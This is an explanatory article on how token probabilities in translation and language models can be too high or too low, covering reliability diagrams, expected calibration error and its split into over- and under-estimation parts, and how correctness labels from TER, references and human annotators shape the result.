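# Over-estimation and under-estimation: how token probabilities in neural sequence models err in two directions

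## What does it mean for a token's probability to be too high or too low?

A neural sequence model, such as a machine translation system or the large language model behind a chatbot, produces a string of symbols, usually text, one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a single character from a vocabulary that the system's builders fix in advance. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and one of those tokens is added to the output. Researchers often interpret that token's probability as the model's confidence that the token is correct. The model over-estimates when its average probability over many tokens is higher than the share of those tokens that are correct, and under-estimates when it is lower. The same model can over-estimate the probabilities of some tokens and under-estimate those of others.

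### How a model writes a sentence

In translation the model starts from a source sentence x and writes target tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, until it produces a special end-of-sequence token. At each step it gives every vocabulary entry a raw score, and a function named the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. These numbers depend on the source and on all the target tokens already in place, so the probability of a whole translation of T tokens is a product:

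$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Every factor on the right is a token probability. The product shrinks quickly as the sentence gets longer. For example, a sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.12. A low sentence probability is therefore poor evidence of a problem with any particular token, which is one reason to study the factors separately.

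What a model writes depends on both its token probabilities and a decoding rule. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, picks the most probable token at every step, but it can miss the most probable sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in *Speech and Language Processing*, using a toy vocabulary of "yes", "ok" and an end marker. The first token is "yes" with probability 0.5 and "ok" with probability 0.4, so greedy decoding picks "yes". The best continuation from there is another "yes" at 0.4, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. But "ok" followed by "ok" has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and greedy decoding never evaluates it because it has already picked "yes".

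Beam search lowers that risk by keeping several partial translations at once. At each step it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps only the k most probable results. With k = 2, it finds the right answer in the toy example because it keeps "ok", the second most probable token, after the first step. The search is still approximate, since comparing every possible sentence would take far too long. Jurafsky and Martin put the usual k for translation between 5 and 10, and describe beam search as the most common decoding method for that task. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search, which does poorly on open-ended text; the usual alternative is to draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability, often after excluding unlikely tokens.

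Confidence here means the probability the model assigned to the token it produced, even if another token was more probable. The decoding rule matters for confidence because only greedy decoding guarantees that each token produced was the most probable at its step. For example, the "ok" that opens the winning sentence above had a probability of 0.4, while another token had 0.5.

### Confidence, accuracy and the gap between them

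Accuracy is the share of tokens in a group that are correct by some stated criterion. A single token is either right or wrong, and one wrong token at 0.7 is no evidence that 0.7 was too high, because three in ten tokens given that probability are expected to be wrong.

A model is calibrated when the two quantities agree at every level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

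$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Suppose a translation model produces 100 tokens, each with confidence 0.7. If 70 of them are correct, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 55 are correct, its probabilities are too high and it over-estimates. If 85 are correct, its probabilities are too low and it under-estimates. The signed gap is average confidence minus accuracy. It is positive when the model over-estimates (+0.15 with 55 correct), negative when it under-estimates (−0.15 with 85 correct) and zero when 70 are correct.

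Some scatter is normal. If the 100 tokens succeeded or failed independently of each other, a perfectly calibrated model would often get 66 or 74 of them right, since the standard deviation is a little under 5. Results of 55 or 85 lie more than three standard deviations out. (Tokens in the same sentence are not really independent, so the true scatter can be wider.)

A model can give probabilities that are too low and still predict well. The under-estimating model in the example got the most tokens right, but its probabilities were lower than its accuracy. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is good or that its probabilities are informative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model which always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its probabilities wouldn't help an editor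 find the wrong 30%.

Calling a token probability "confidence" also suggests that it measures how likely the token is to be correct, which it may not. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, object that these probabilities reflect certainty among alternatives rather than correctness. When two synonyms would both fit, the model has to divide the probability between them. The signed gap is still well defined, because it compares the model's probability with a count of correct tokens, whatever the reason for the difference.

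### Reading a reliability diagram

Few tokens have exactly the same probability, so researchers can't check calibration separately at each value. They sort the tokens into bins, often ten or twenty of equal width (0.6 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.8), and compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each one. A reliability diagram plots the results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model over-estimates in bins where the point falls below the diagonal, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and under-estimates in bins where the point falls above it. A point's vertical distance from the diagonal is the difference between confidence and accuracy in that bin.

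The curve can also be flatter than the diagonal. It starts above the diagonal among low-confidence tokens on the left, crosses it somewhere in the middle, and ends below it on the right. The table gives invented figures for such a model, with 1,000 tokens in only three bins to keep the arithmetic short.

| Tokens in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
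| 200 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 | under-estimation |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | calibrated |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.78 | +0.12 | over-estimation |

The model can err in both directions because the errors fall on different tokens. Its low probabilities are too low and its high ones too high. A curve steeper than the diagonal would show the reverse pattern. The averages over all 1,000 tokens almost entirely hide both errors. Mean confidence is 0.69 and mean accuracy is 0.66, which makes the model look fairly well calibrated.

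A reliability diagram also does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues note. A large gap on the left may involve a handful of tokens, while a small one on the right covers half the output. Some authors, including Marashian and colleagues, therefore shade the bars by density.

### The usual summary number, and what it throws away

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one figure and does take the counts into account. With N tokens sorted into M bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ tokens,

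$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here conf is the average confidence in the bin and acc is the bin's accuracy. For the invented model, ECE is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.09.

The vertical bars take the absolute value of each gap, which discards its direction. The model in the table therefore has the same ECE as a model that over-estimates by 0.09 in every bin and one that under-estimates by 0.09 in every bin, though a user would want to treat the three differently. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) also point out in *V-ECE* that calibration errors in general give no direction.

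Removing the absolute value bars doesn't solve the problem, because the positive and negative gaps then cancel, and the model in the table scores 0.03. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a signed score like this and warns that a low value may mean either good calibration or cancellation. It also subtracts in the other order, accuracy minus confidence, so a negative value there means over-estimation. The sign convention is worth checking in any paper. Adding up the positive and negative bins separately works better, because it splits ECE into an over-estimation part and an under-estimation part.

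ECE has faults unrelated to direction. It depends on where the bins begin and end, and random scatter inside them pushes it upward, so even a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero, as Berta and colleagues explain. Small differences in ECE between two models therefore deserve little weight.

### Whose earlier tokens? Teacher forcing and inference

The same model can produce two quite different reliability diagrams for the same source sentences, depending on which earlier tokens it is given.

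During training, a translation model learns to predict each token of a reference translation from the reference tokens before it. For example, if the reference for "The green witch arrived" is "llegó la bruja verde", the model predicts the third token from "llegó la", even if it would have begun the sentence some other way. This is called teacher forcing. At inference, when the model translates a sentence for a user, it has no reference, so it must continue from the tokens it has already produced, even if they are wrong.

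*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) gave this mismatch its usual name, exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to human text and never to its own output. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio et al., 2015) explains that an early mistake can make the next one more likely, because it goes back into the model as input and puts the model in a situation unlike any it met in training.

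The mechanism is clearer than how much harm it does. Bengio and colleagues replaced some of the true earlier tokens in training with the model's own guesses. On an image-captioning task, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. But using random tokens instead also raised it slightly, to 29.2, so part of the gain may come from training on noisier input and have little to do with the mismatch. A decade later, *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reported a considerable loss of quality when a model of audio tokens had to continue from its own output, but cited experiments in which the effect on text models was minor. Developers who train a small language model to imitate a larger one still take the problem seriously. According to *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026), a common remedy is to train the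 smaller model on its own output with corrections from the larger one.

The distinction between teacher forcing and free generation matters for calibration even if translation quality barely suffers. The standard training objective rewards probabilities that match the true frequencies of the next token. This gives some reason to expect calibration under teacher forcing, where test conditions resemble training conditions, but not when the model continues a sentence it began itself. Tokens are also harder to judge in free generation. Under teacher forcing, a prediction is correct if it matches the reference token at the same position, but a free translation may be longer or shorter than the reference or use a different word order. For example, "La bruja verde llegó" is good Spanish but doesn't match the reference above at any position. A description of a translation model as "well calibrated"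 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the two conditions applied.

### Where the two terms come from

Calibration was first studied in forecasts, in a literature that Berta and colleagues trace to the 1970s and 1980s. Psychologists applied the same idea to human judgement. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report on how people assess their own general knowledge, summarizes the usual finding that, on moderately difficult questions, people who put their chance of being right at 0.9 are typically right about 75% of the time, a signed gap of about +0.15.

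The modern discussion in machine learning starts with a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. Work from 2005 had found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-way classification tasks. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident about them. After that paper, most researchers expected to find over-confidence.

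In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Wang, Tu and colleagues used "over-estimation" for confidence above accuracy and "under-estimation" for confidence below it. They found both in translation models at inference, with under-estimation among the low-confidence tokens. On English–German, the gap between confidence and accuracy was more than ten times as large at inference as under teacher forcing.

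Other papers call the same two errors "over-confidence" and "under-confidence", and many use both sets of terms interchangeably. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, describe most of their models as overly confident and the end-of-sequence token in some of them as over-estimated. Marashian and colleagues use "underestimate" for their own results and "under-confidence" when they discuss earlier work.

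## When does a generated token count as correct?

Confidence can be read directly from the model's probabilities, but measuring accuracy requires deciding which tokens are correct. Several criteria are possible, and the same probabilities can be too high under one and too low under another. Suppose a reference translation reads "the minister resigned yesterday" and a model writes "yesterday the minister quit", with an average confidence of 0.7 over the four words.

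| Criterion | Words accepted | Accuracy | Signed gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word at the same position | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | +0.70 | over-estimation |
| TER labels, after one shift | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | −0.05 | under-estimation |
| Human reader | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | −0.30 | under-estimation |

TER is the translation error rate, a count of the edits that turn an output into a reference. Four words are too few to judge a model's calibration, but the gaps would be the same if thousands of sentences turned out like this one.

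### Matching the reference token

Exact matching under teacher forcing counts synonyms as errors, but this doesn't necessarily make the model look over-confident. Suppose that after "the minister", translators write "resigned" 60% of the time and "quit" 30% of the time. A model that has learned those frequencies predicts "resigned" with a probability of 0.6 and matches the reference 60% of the time, so it is calibrated.

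Translations generated at inference don't line up with the reference in this way, so Wang and colleagues switched to TER labels for them. On English–German, the gap was 15.83 percentage points at inference and 1.39 under teacher forcing. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the mismatch between training and inference, but the criterion for correctness changed as well. Teacher forcing steers the model toward the reference's wording by feeding it the reference's earlier tokens, whereas at inference the model can choose a different wording that is just as good, and TER will count some of it as wrong. Some of the increase may therefore come from the labels, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

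### How TER labels a free translation

Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define TER as the smallest number of edits that makes the output match a reference, divided by the length of the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word, or shifts a run of adjacent words to another place. Every edit counts as 1, no matter how many words a shift moves or how far it moves them. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit.

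Finding the smallest set of edits is very slow once shifts are allowed, so the software approximates it. It calculates how many insertions, deletions and substitutions the sentence needs, tries the possible shifts, and makes the one that lowers that number most. It repeats this until no shift helps. The moved words must exactly match the reference words at their destination, and both must have been unmatched before the shift.

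Without a shift, the output in the example needs three edits: deleting "yesterday" at the start, replacing "quit" with "resigned", and inserting "yesterday" at the end. With a shift, it needs only two: moving "yesterday" to the end and replacing "quit". Wang and colleagues then use the final alignment to label each output word C (correct), S (substitution) or I (insertion, a word with no counterpart in the reference). Here "yesterday", "the" and "minister" get C and "quit" gets S, so accuracy is 0.75.

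The sentence's TER is 2/4, or 50%, even though three quarters of its words are correct, because the shift counts as an edit but the moved word still counts as correct. Subtracting TER from 1 therefore doesn't give token accuracy. If shifts weren't allowed, "yesterday" would be a surplus word, accuracy would fall to 0.5, and the model would over-estimate by 20 points. Wang and colleagues set the maximum shift distance to 50 and switched off the tool's text normalisation.

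The letter I, for insertion, can cause confusion because Snover and colleagues use it for a word missing from the output, while Wang and colleagues use it for a word that the output should not contain.

### Words that are missing

If the model had written only "the minister quit", a reader could accept all three words and still object that "yesterday" is missing. A missing word has no probability and isn't in any confidence bin, so a translation can leave out half the source and still have perfect token accuracy.

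Wang and colleagues also wanted to study omissions, which they call under-translation. TER labels a reference word D, for deletion, if it has no counterpart in the output. They map this label onto the generated sequence with a simple heuristic, which their paper describes in one sentence and illustrates with one example. They use the label to analyze which translation errors accompany which kind of miscalibration, but they calculate the accuracy in their ECE from C, S and I. An output token labeled D may be a good translation, so a correlation between D labels and under-estimation is evidence about tokens near an omission, which aren't necessarily wrong.

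Researchers in quality estimation, who predict how good a translation is without a reference, handle omissions more directly. In *MLQE-PE*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared machine translations with post-edits, which are versions that a person has corrected. They tagged each word of the machine translation OK or BAD. They also tagged each gap between words, using BAD if the post-editor had inserted something there. In an English–German example from *OpenKiwi* (2019), a software package for this task, the correction takes four insertions, three replacements and one deletion. The insertions, half of the edits, supply missing words and so leave no BAD tag on any output word. Gap tags record these omissions, but a calibration measure can't include them because the model gives no probability to a gap.

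### Human labels and TER labels

An alternative is to ask people which words are wrong. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, did this for 200 Chinese–English translations, labelling only definite mistakes as BAD and leaving out uncertain cases. Of the BAD words, 35.8% had high probabilities, and 24.9% of the OK words had low ones. Lu and colleagues call these words over-confident and under-confident, but the percentages don't show whether the model's probabilities are above or below its accuracy, since even a calibrated model would give some wrong words high probabilities and some correct words low ones. Leaving out the uncertain words also changes the measured accuracy, by an amount that depends on how many of them were errors.

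The best evidence on how far people and TER disagree comes from *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023). To build its dataset, HJQE, translators relabelled the words in MLQE-PE's English–German and English–Chinese translations, which already had TER-based tags. The translators saw the source and the machine translation but not the post-edit. They marked words that distorted the meaning or broke the target language's grammar, and ignored minor mismatches such as synonyms and punctuation. Two people labelled each sentence, and if they disagreed, it went to another two until a pair agreed.

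In the English–German training sentences (112,342 tokens), TER tagged 28.15% of words as BAD, while the translators tagged 9.62%. In the English–Chinese sentences (120,015 tokens), the shares were 54.33% and 16.62%. Accuracy on the English–Chinese text is thus about 46% according to TER and 83% according to the translators. If the model that wrote this text had an average confidence between those figures, it would over-estimate overall by the TER tags and under-estimate overall by the translators' tags.

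Yang and colleagues trace many of the extra BAD tags to synonyms and reordering. In one example, the Chinese translation of "It is happy for me to be asked to speak here" opens with the words for "I am very happy". The post-edit moves those words to the end, so TER tags them BAD. In the validation set of 1,000 English–Chinese sentences, the translators found nothing wrong in 499, but only 5 had no BAD tags from TER.

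Translators are sometimes stricter than TER. When a clause is badly wrong, a translator tends to mark all of it, while TER leaves unmarked the few words that happen to match. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a man "impaled on hooks" is merely bumped against one in the Chinese output. The translators marked the whole clause as wrong, and TER marked only fragments of it. The two sets of labels therefore disagree about which words are wrong as well as how many. An error detector that Yang and colleagues trained on the TER tags scored 22.5 against the English–Chinese translators' tags, on a correlation scale where 100 is perfect. The same detector trained on human tags scored 45.8.

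These figures don't carry over directly to the labels that Wang and colleagues used. The tags in HJQE's comparison count moved words as errors, while a TER shift would often let them count as correct. The tags also come from post-edits, which stay close to the machine's wording, whereas Wang and colleagues compared their output with independent references. The first difference makes the HJQE comparison stricter and the second makes it more lenient, but no experiment here measures the net effect.

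The number of edits is also a poor guide to how bad a translation is. One English–Chinese translation in MLQE-PE renders the bars of a cage as a pub. Annotators scored its quality at 33 out of 100, but the edit rate was only 0.33 because the correction was small. A literal translation of a sentence about two people who fought to a standstill kept the meaning and scored 73, but the post-editor rewrote so much of it that the edit rate was 1.00. Fomicheva and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.21 between quality scores and edit rates for English–Chinese, and −0.76 for Romanian–English, the language pair where the two agreed most.

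TER tags are repeatable. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, regenerated them from outputs and post-edits, and the new tags correlated at 0.963 with the released ones over 633,988 tokens. This is evidence that the procedure is consistent, but it doesn't show whether a word tagged BAD is a mistake.

### Error spans, and who marks them

Human evaluators often mark stretches of text instead of judging every word. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a protocol in which annotators highlight anything wrong in the translation, from single characters to whole sentences. They label each error minor, such as a lapse in grammar or style, or major, such as a change of meaning, and record omissions with a special tag. When researchers turn spans into token labels, every token outside a span counts as correct.

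One mistake can produce several wrong tokens. A German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used a verb that means entering data, which also takes a different auxiliary from the verb for going in. The annotator marked both the verb and the auxiliary. Measured accuracy also depends on whether minor errors count, and about two thirds of the errors in the study were minor. Marashian and colleagues compared large language models' probabilities with error annotations of this kind, counting both minor and major errors, and found that the miscalibrated probabilities were too low. Counting only major errors would have raised the measured accuracy and made the probabilities look even lower relative to it.

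The choice of annotators can matter more than the choice of protocol. Kocmi and colleagues compared four rounds of annotation on the same English–German translations. Two rounds used their own protocol and averaged 0.45 and 1.00 error spans per segment. The other two used an older protocol, in which trained specialists also classify each error, and averaged 0.53 and 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the more than sixfold difference between the two older-protocol rounds mainly to the different groups of annotators.

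Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators*, report similar disagreement between editors at the level of single tokens. Six professionals per language each post-edited translations from English into Italian and Dutch. The share of tokens they changed ranged from 6% to 22% for Italian and from 7% to 34% for Dutch. If unchanged tokens count as correct, a model with an average confidence of 0.8 on the Dutch text would have under-estimated its accuracy by 13 points according to the least active editor and over-estimated it by 14 points according to the most active.

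The editors also differed in which words they changed. Sarti and colleagues measured the overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 when two people mark exactly the same tokens. The average was 0.39 for Italian and 0.43 for Dutch. One source sentence asked why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, and the Italian output translated this literally as having to make an extra jump. One editor replaced the jump with a step, another used an Italian idiom about death-defying leaps, and a third rewrote nearly the whole sentence. All three had noticed the same problem, but their edits would give quite different token labels.

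Editing is partly a matter of taste, so these figures probably exaggerate disagreement about what is wrong. But agreement is modest even when annotators look specifically for errors. In an English–Croatian evaluation, *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) reports Cohen's kappa values of about 0.5, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. In one case the two annotators disagreed about how many words a word-order error covered. The HJQE labels look more consistent because the procedure kept reassigning sentences until two people agreed, which hides how often the first two annotators disagreed.

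Sarti and colleagues recommend collecting several sets of labels, and they also count how many editors changed each token. Calibration studies could use such counts. If five of six editors leave a token alone, a study could score it as five sixths correct, then compare the model's average confidence with the average of these scores.

### One reference or several

A single reference shows only one of many acceptable translations. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) found that, in speech translation, annotators usually accepted more than one candidate for the next token. Adding references should therefore make TER reject fewer good words. In the example, a second reference, "the minister quit yesterday", would raise accuracy from 0.75 to 1 because the software uses the reference closest to the output.

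Snover and colleagues measured the effect on 100 Arabic sentences that two systems had translated into English. TER averaged 57.0% with one reference, 51.0% with three and 49.6% with four. They then had people make the fewest edits needed for each output to be fluent and match the meaning of the references, and used the edited version as the only reference. TER fell to 33.5%. The largest drop was in substitutions, from 25.8 to 14.6 per 100 reference words, which they attributed to synonyms. In an earlier pilot with more experienced editors, TER fell by about half instead of a third, so the score still depends on who edits the output.

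They conclude that ordinary TER overestimates the true error rate. If TER rejects good words, measured accuracy is too low, so over-estimation looks larger than it is and under-estimation looks smaller. The code that Wang and colleagues published takes one reference file, so some of the over-estimation they report may be an effect of strict labels. Strict labels are less likely to explain the under-estimation, since a more generous criterion would generally increase it. The main exception is accidental matches inside a bad clause, which make measured accuracy too high.

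### When a word is several tokens

People label words or characters, but models often produce fragments of words, so researchers need a rule for turning those labels into token labels. Marashian and colleagues count every token in a marked word as wrong. Sarti and colleagues count a token as wrong if an annotator marked or edited any of its characters. Suppose a model writes the Italian verb "installare" as "install" and "are", and an editor changes only the ending. Sarti and colleagues would count only "are" as wrong, while Marashian and colleagues would count both tokens as wrong.

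Giving every piece of a word the same label can affect the direction of the error, because later pieces are often easy to predict. Suppose a word has three pieces with probabilities 0.40, 0.95 and 0.98. If the word is a mistranslation, the uncertain choice was the first piece, and the other two only complete it. Labelling all three "wrong" puts two errors in the high-confidence bin and pushes it toward over-estimation. If the word is right, the same rule adds two successes to that bin. The average also counts long, rare words several times and common words usually once.

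Wang and colleagues' code requires one probability for each token in the output file that it compares with the reference, which suggests that TER aligns whatever units the file contains. If those units are word fragments, part of a wrong word could be labeled C (correct) because the right word contains the same fragment. Scoring whole words would avoid this, but it requires a rule for combining the fragments' probabilities and no longer measures the model's confidence in individual tokens.

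### What a calibration result has to specify

A paper that claims a model over-estimates or under-estimates should state whether tokens had to match a reference, be marked correct by TER or satisfy a human reader. If it uses TER, it should also report the number of references, whether they were independent translations or post-edits, and the settings for shifts and capitalization. If it uses human labels, it should report the instructions on synonyms, minor errors and doubtful cases, the number of annotators, and how often they agreed. In either case, it should explain how it handled omissions and labeled fragments.

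If papers published the accuracy in each bin alongside ECE, readers could work out how much a stricter or more lenient criterion would have to change that accuracy to turn over-estimation into under-estimation, or the reverse. A more direct check is to score the same tokens twice, once with single-reference TER and once with human labels that allow synonyms and reordering. A bin where the probabilities exceed accuracy by both measures is much better evidence of over-estimation than one where they do so by TER alone.

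## How are the two directions measured separately?

Together, ECE and the net gap (mean confidence minus mean accuracy over all tokens) are enough to work out how much of a model's error lies in each direction. Neither is enough alone, because ECE doesn't show the direction of errors and opposite errors cancel in the net gap.

### Splitting ECE in two

Let $w_m$ be the share of all tokens that fall in bin m, and $g_m$ that bin's signed gap. The over-part, O, adds up the weighted gaps of the bins where confidence is above accuracy. The under-part, U, does the same for the bins where confidence is below accuracy, with the minus signs removed:

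$$O = \sum_{m:\,g_m>0} w_m\,g_m \qquad\qquad U = \sum_{m:\,g_m<0} w_m\,|g_m|$$

Every bin with a gap belongs to one of these sums, so ECE = O + U. The net gap is the sum of all the weighted gaps with their signs intact, so it equals O − U. Solving the two equations gives

$$O = \frac{\text{ECE} + \text{net gap}}{2} \qquad\qquad U = \frac{\text{ECE} - \text{net gap}}{2}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 invented tokens.

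| Tokens | Average confidence | Accuracy | Correct tokens implied by confidence | Tokens actually correct | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 60 | 90 | 0.03 to U |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 180 | 180 | none |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 460 | 400 | 0.06 to O |

The top bin has 60 fewer correct tokens than its confidences imply, and the bottom bin has 30 more. Dividing by the total of 1,000 tokens gives over-estimation O = 0.06 and under-estimation U = 0.03, which add up to an ECE of 0.09. Mean confidence is 0.70 and mean accuracy is 0.67, so the net gap is 0.03. The average of the ECE and the net gap, (0.09 + 0.03)/2, is 0.06, which matches O.

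The formula can also recover the split for papers that don't report it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the net gap alongside ECE. It studies confidence that models state in words, not token probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. On questions about life expectancy, GPT-4o had an average confidence of 59.8%, an accuracy of 54.5% and an ECE of 8.5 points, so O was 6.9 and U was 1.6. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 4.0 points and a net gap of −1.4, which gives 1.3 points of over-estimation and 2.7 of under-estimation. These partly cancel, so the net gap alone makes the model look almost perfectly calibrated.

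O and U each combine the share of tokens affected with the size of the gap. A U of 0.03 can come from a gap of 0.15 on a fifth of the tokens, as here, or a gap of 0.03 on all of them. Dividing U by the share of tokens in the under-estimated bins gives the average gap among those tokens, so a paper that reports U should report that share too.

### Opposite errors in the same bin

The measured split depends on how the tokens are binned. If all 1,000 tokens went into a single bin, its average confidence would be 0.70 and its accuracy 0.67. O would then be 0.03, half its actual size, and U would be zero, which would hide the under-estimation.

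Both parts fall by 0.03. They must fall equally because merging bins doesn't change the net gap, O − U. Merging two bins with opposite gaps lowers each part by the smaller of the two weighted gaps, while merging two bins with gaps in the same direction lowers neither. When the parts do fall, the smaller one loses a larger share of its value and can fall to zero.

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) describe this cancellation in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* and warn that it makes improvements hard to interpret, since a lower ECE may result from better probabilities or just from more cancellation inside the bins. Narrower bins reduce the problem, but each one holds fewer tokens, so its accuracy is less certain.

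The placement of the bin edges also matters. Neural networks tend to give very confident predictions, so with bins of equal width, one or two bins near the top can hold most of the data. Equal-mass bins instead each hold the same number of predictions. Nixon and colleagues ranked several recalibration methods using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and checked how well the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, where 1 means identical rankings.

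Equal-mass bins can hide under-estimation, however. Suppose a model under-estimates only its least confident 5% of tokens. With ten equal-mass bins, those tokens share the bottom bin with an equal number of others, and any over-estimation among the others cancels part of U. Computing O and U with both kinds of bin, and with several numbers of bins, reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that one direction is absent.

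Even very narrow bins can't separate different kinds of token that have the same confidence. Suppose half the tokens at 0.7 mark the end of a sentence and are right 50% of the time, while the other half are ordinary words and are right 90% of the time. The bin's accuracy is 0.7, so it adds nothing to O or U, although the model over-estimates the first kind by 0.2 and under-estimates the second by 0.2. Nixon and colleagues found a large effect of this sort in an image classifier with ten categories. After they recalibrated it by replacing each probability with the accuracy in its bin, its ECE was 0.0070, but the average error was 0.0212 when they computed it separately for each category. A claim about a particular kind of token therefore requires computing O and U on those tokens alone.

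### Sampling noise raises both parts

Cancellation makes O and U too small, while random scatter makes them too large. Even in a bin with no real gap between confidence and accuracy, the measured accuracy will come out slightly above or below confidence by chance. Such a bin adds to O if accuracy is below confidence and to U if it is above, and it never subtracts from either.

On average, noise raises O and U by the same amount. The net gap involves no absolute values, so its errors average out to zero over many samples. Because O − U equals the net gap in every sample, the average increase in O must match the average increase in U. Each therefore accounts for half of the upward bias in ECE.

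Suppose a perfectly calibrated model produces 1,000 independent tokens with the confidences in the table. Its ECE will be about 0.017 on average, with 0.008 in each part. Cutting each of the three bins into ten raises the average ECE to about 0.053, or 0.027 in each part. The under-part is then nearly as large as the real one of 0.03 in the example, although this model doesn't under-estimate at all.

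In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated data from a perfectly calibrated model, with confidences distributed like those of a real image classifier. They computed ECE a million times on samples of 200 predictions, and the estimates were systematically large although the true error was zero. They found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and that equal-mass bins reduce it. For a miscalibrated model, the estimate can be too high or too low, depending on whether noise or cancellation has the larger effect. The best number of bins grows with the sample size.

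They propose choosing that number automatically, starting with two equal-mass bins and adding more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. This assumes that any dip is noise. They tested the method on ten image classifiers by using it to pick the best of three recalibration methods. It picked correctly seven times, compared with three for ordinary ECE. Because the method produces ordinary bins, O and U can be computed in the usual way. With little data, though, it may stop at a few bins, and opposite errors can then cancel inside them.

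Another method they recommend estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it. Berta and colleagues note that this estimator applies only to squared gaps, so it doesn't yield O and U as defined here. A rough substitute is a simulation that keeps the model's confidences, repeatedly labels each token correct at random with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes O and U each time. The averages estimate the O and U that noise alone would produce if the model were calibrated. Subtracting them in full would usually overcorrect, because noise adds little in bins where the real gap is large.

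Noise and cancellation both shift O and U equally on average, so the difference between O and U is more reliable than either value alone. A paper can therefore present fairly strong evidence about which direction of error is larger, but poor evidence that the smaller one exists.

### Threshold shares

Wang and colleagues instead report the percentages of tokens that are over-estimated and under-estimated. They calculate the gap in each bin and label its tokens well calibrated if the gap is below a threshold. They label the remaining tokens over-estimated or under-estimated according to the sign of the gap.

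These threshold shares show how many tokens are affected, but they depend heavily on the threshold. In the table above, the gaps are −0.15, 0 and +0.12. With a threshold of 0.09, 50% of the tokens count as over-estimated and 20% as under-estimated, so the model appears to err mostly upward. With a threshold of 0.13, the over-estimated share falls to 0% while the under-estimated share stays at 20%, so the same model appears to err only downward.

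Wang and colleagues analyzed translation errors with the threshold set to the ECE they had measured on each language pair's development data. They don't state a threshold for the tables that compare different models on English–German, either in the paper or in the README published with their code.

The reported results put an upper limit on the threshold. A model trained with a graduated form of label smoothing had an ECE of 5.07 points, with 29.1% of tokens over-estimated and 31.6% under-estimated. If these are shares of all tokens, 60.7% of them lie in bins whose gap is at least the threshold, so ECE must be at least 0.607 times the threshold. The threshold for that model was therefore at most about 8.35 points. The ordinary model's ECE of 14.26 points is too high to have been the threshold for both models, so the threshold was either a smaller fixed value or one that changed with each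 model's own ECE.

A threshold that moves with ECE can make errors in one direction appear to increase when they haven't. Suppose the middle bin in the example had a gap of −0.07 instead of zero. ECE would be 0.111, and with that as the threshold, 20% of tokens would count as under-estimated. Suppose a correction then removes all the over-estimation in the top bin and changes nothing else. ECE falls to 0.051, which is smaller than the middle bin's gap, so the under-estimated share rises to 50%. U is 0.051 both before and after the correction, and with a fixed threshold the share would not have changed either.

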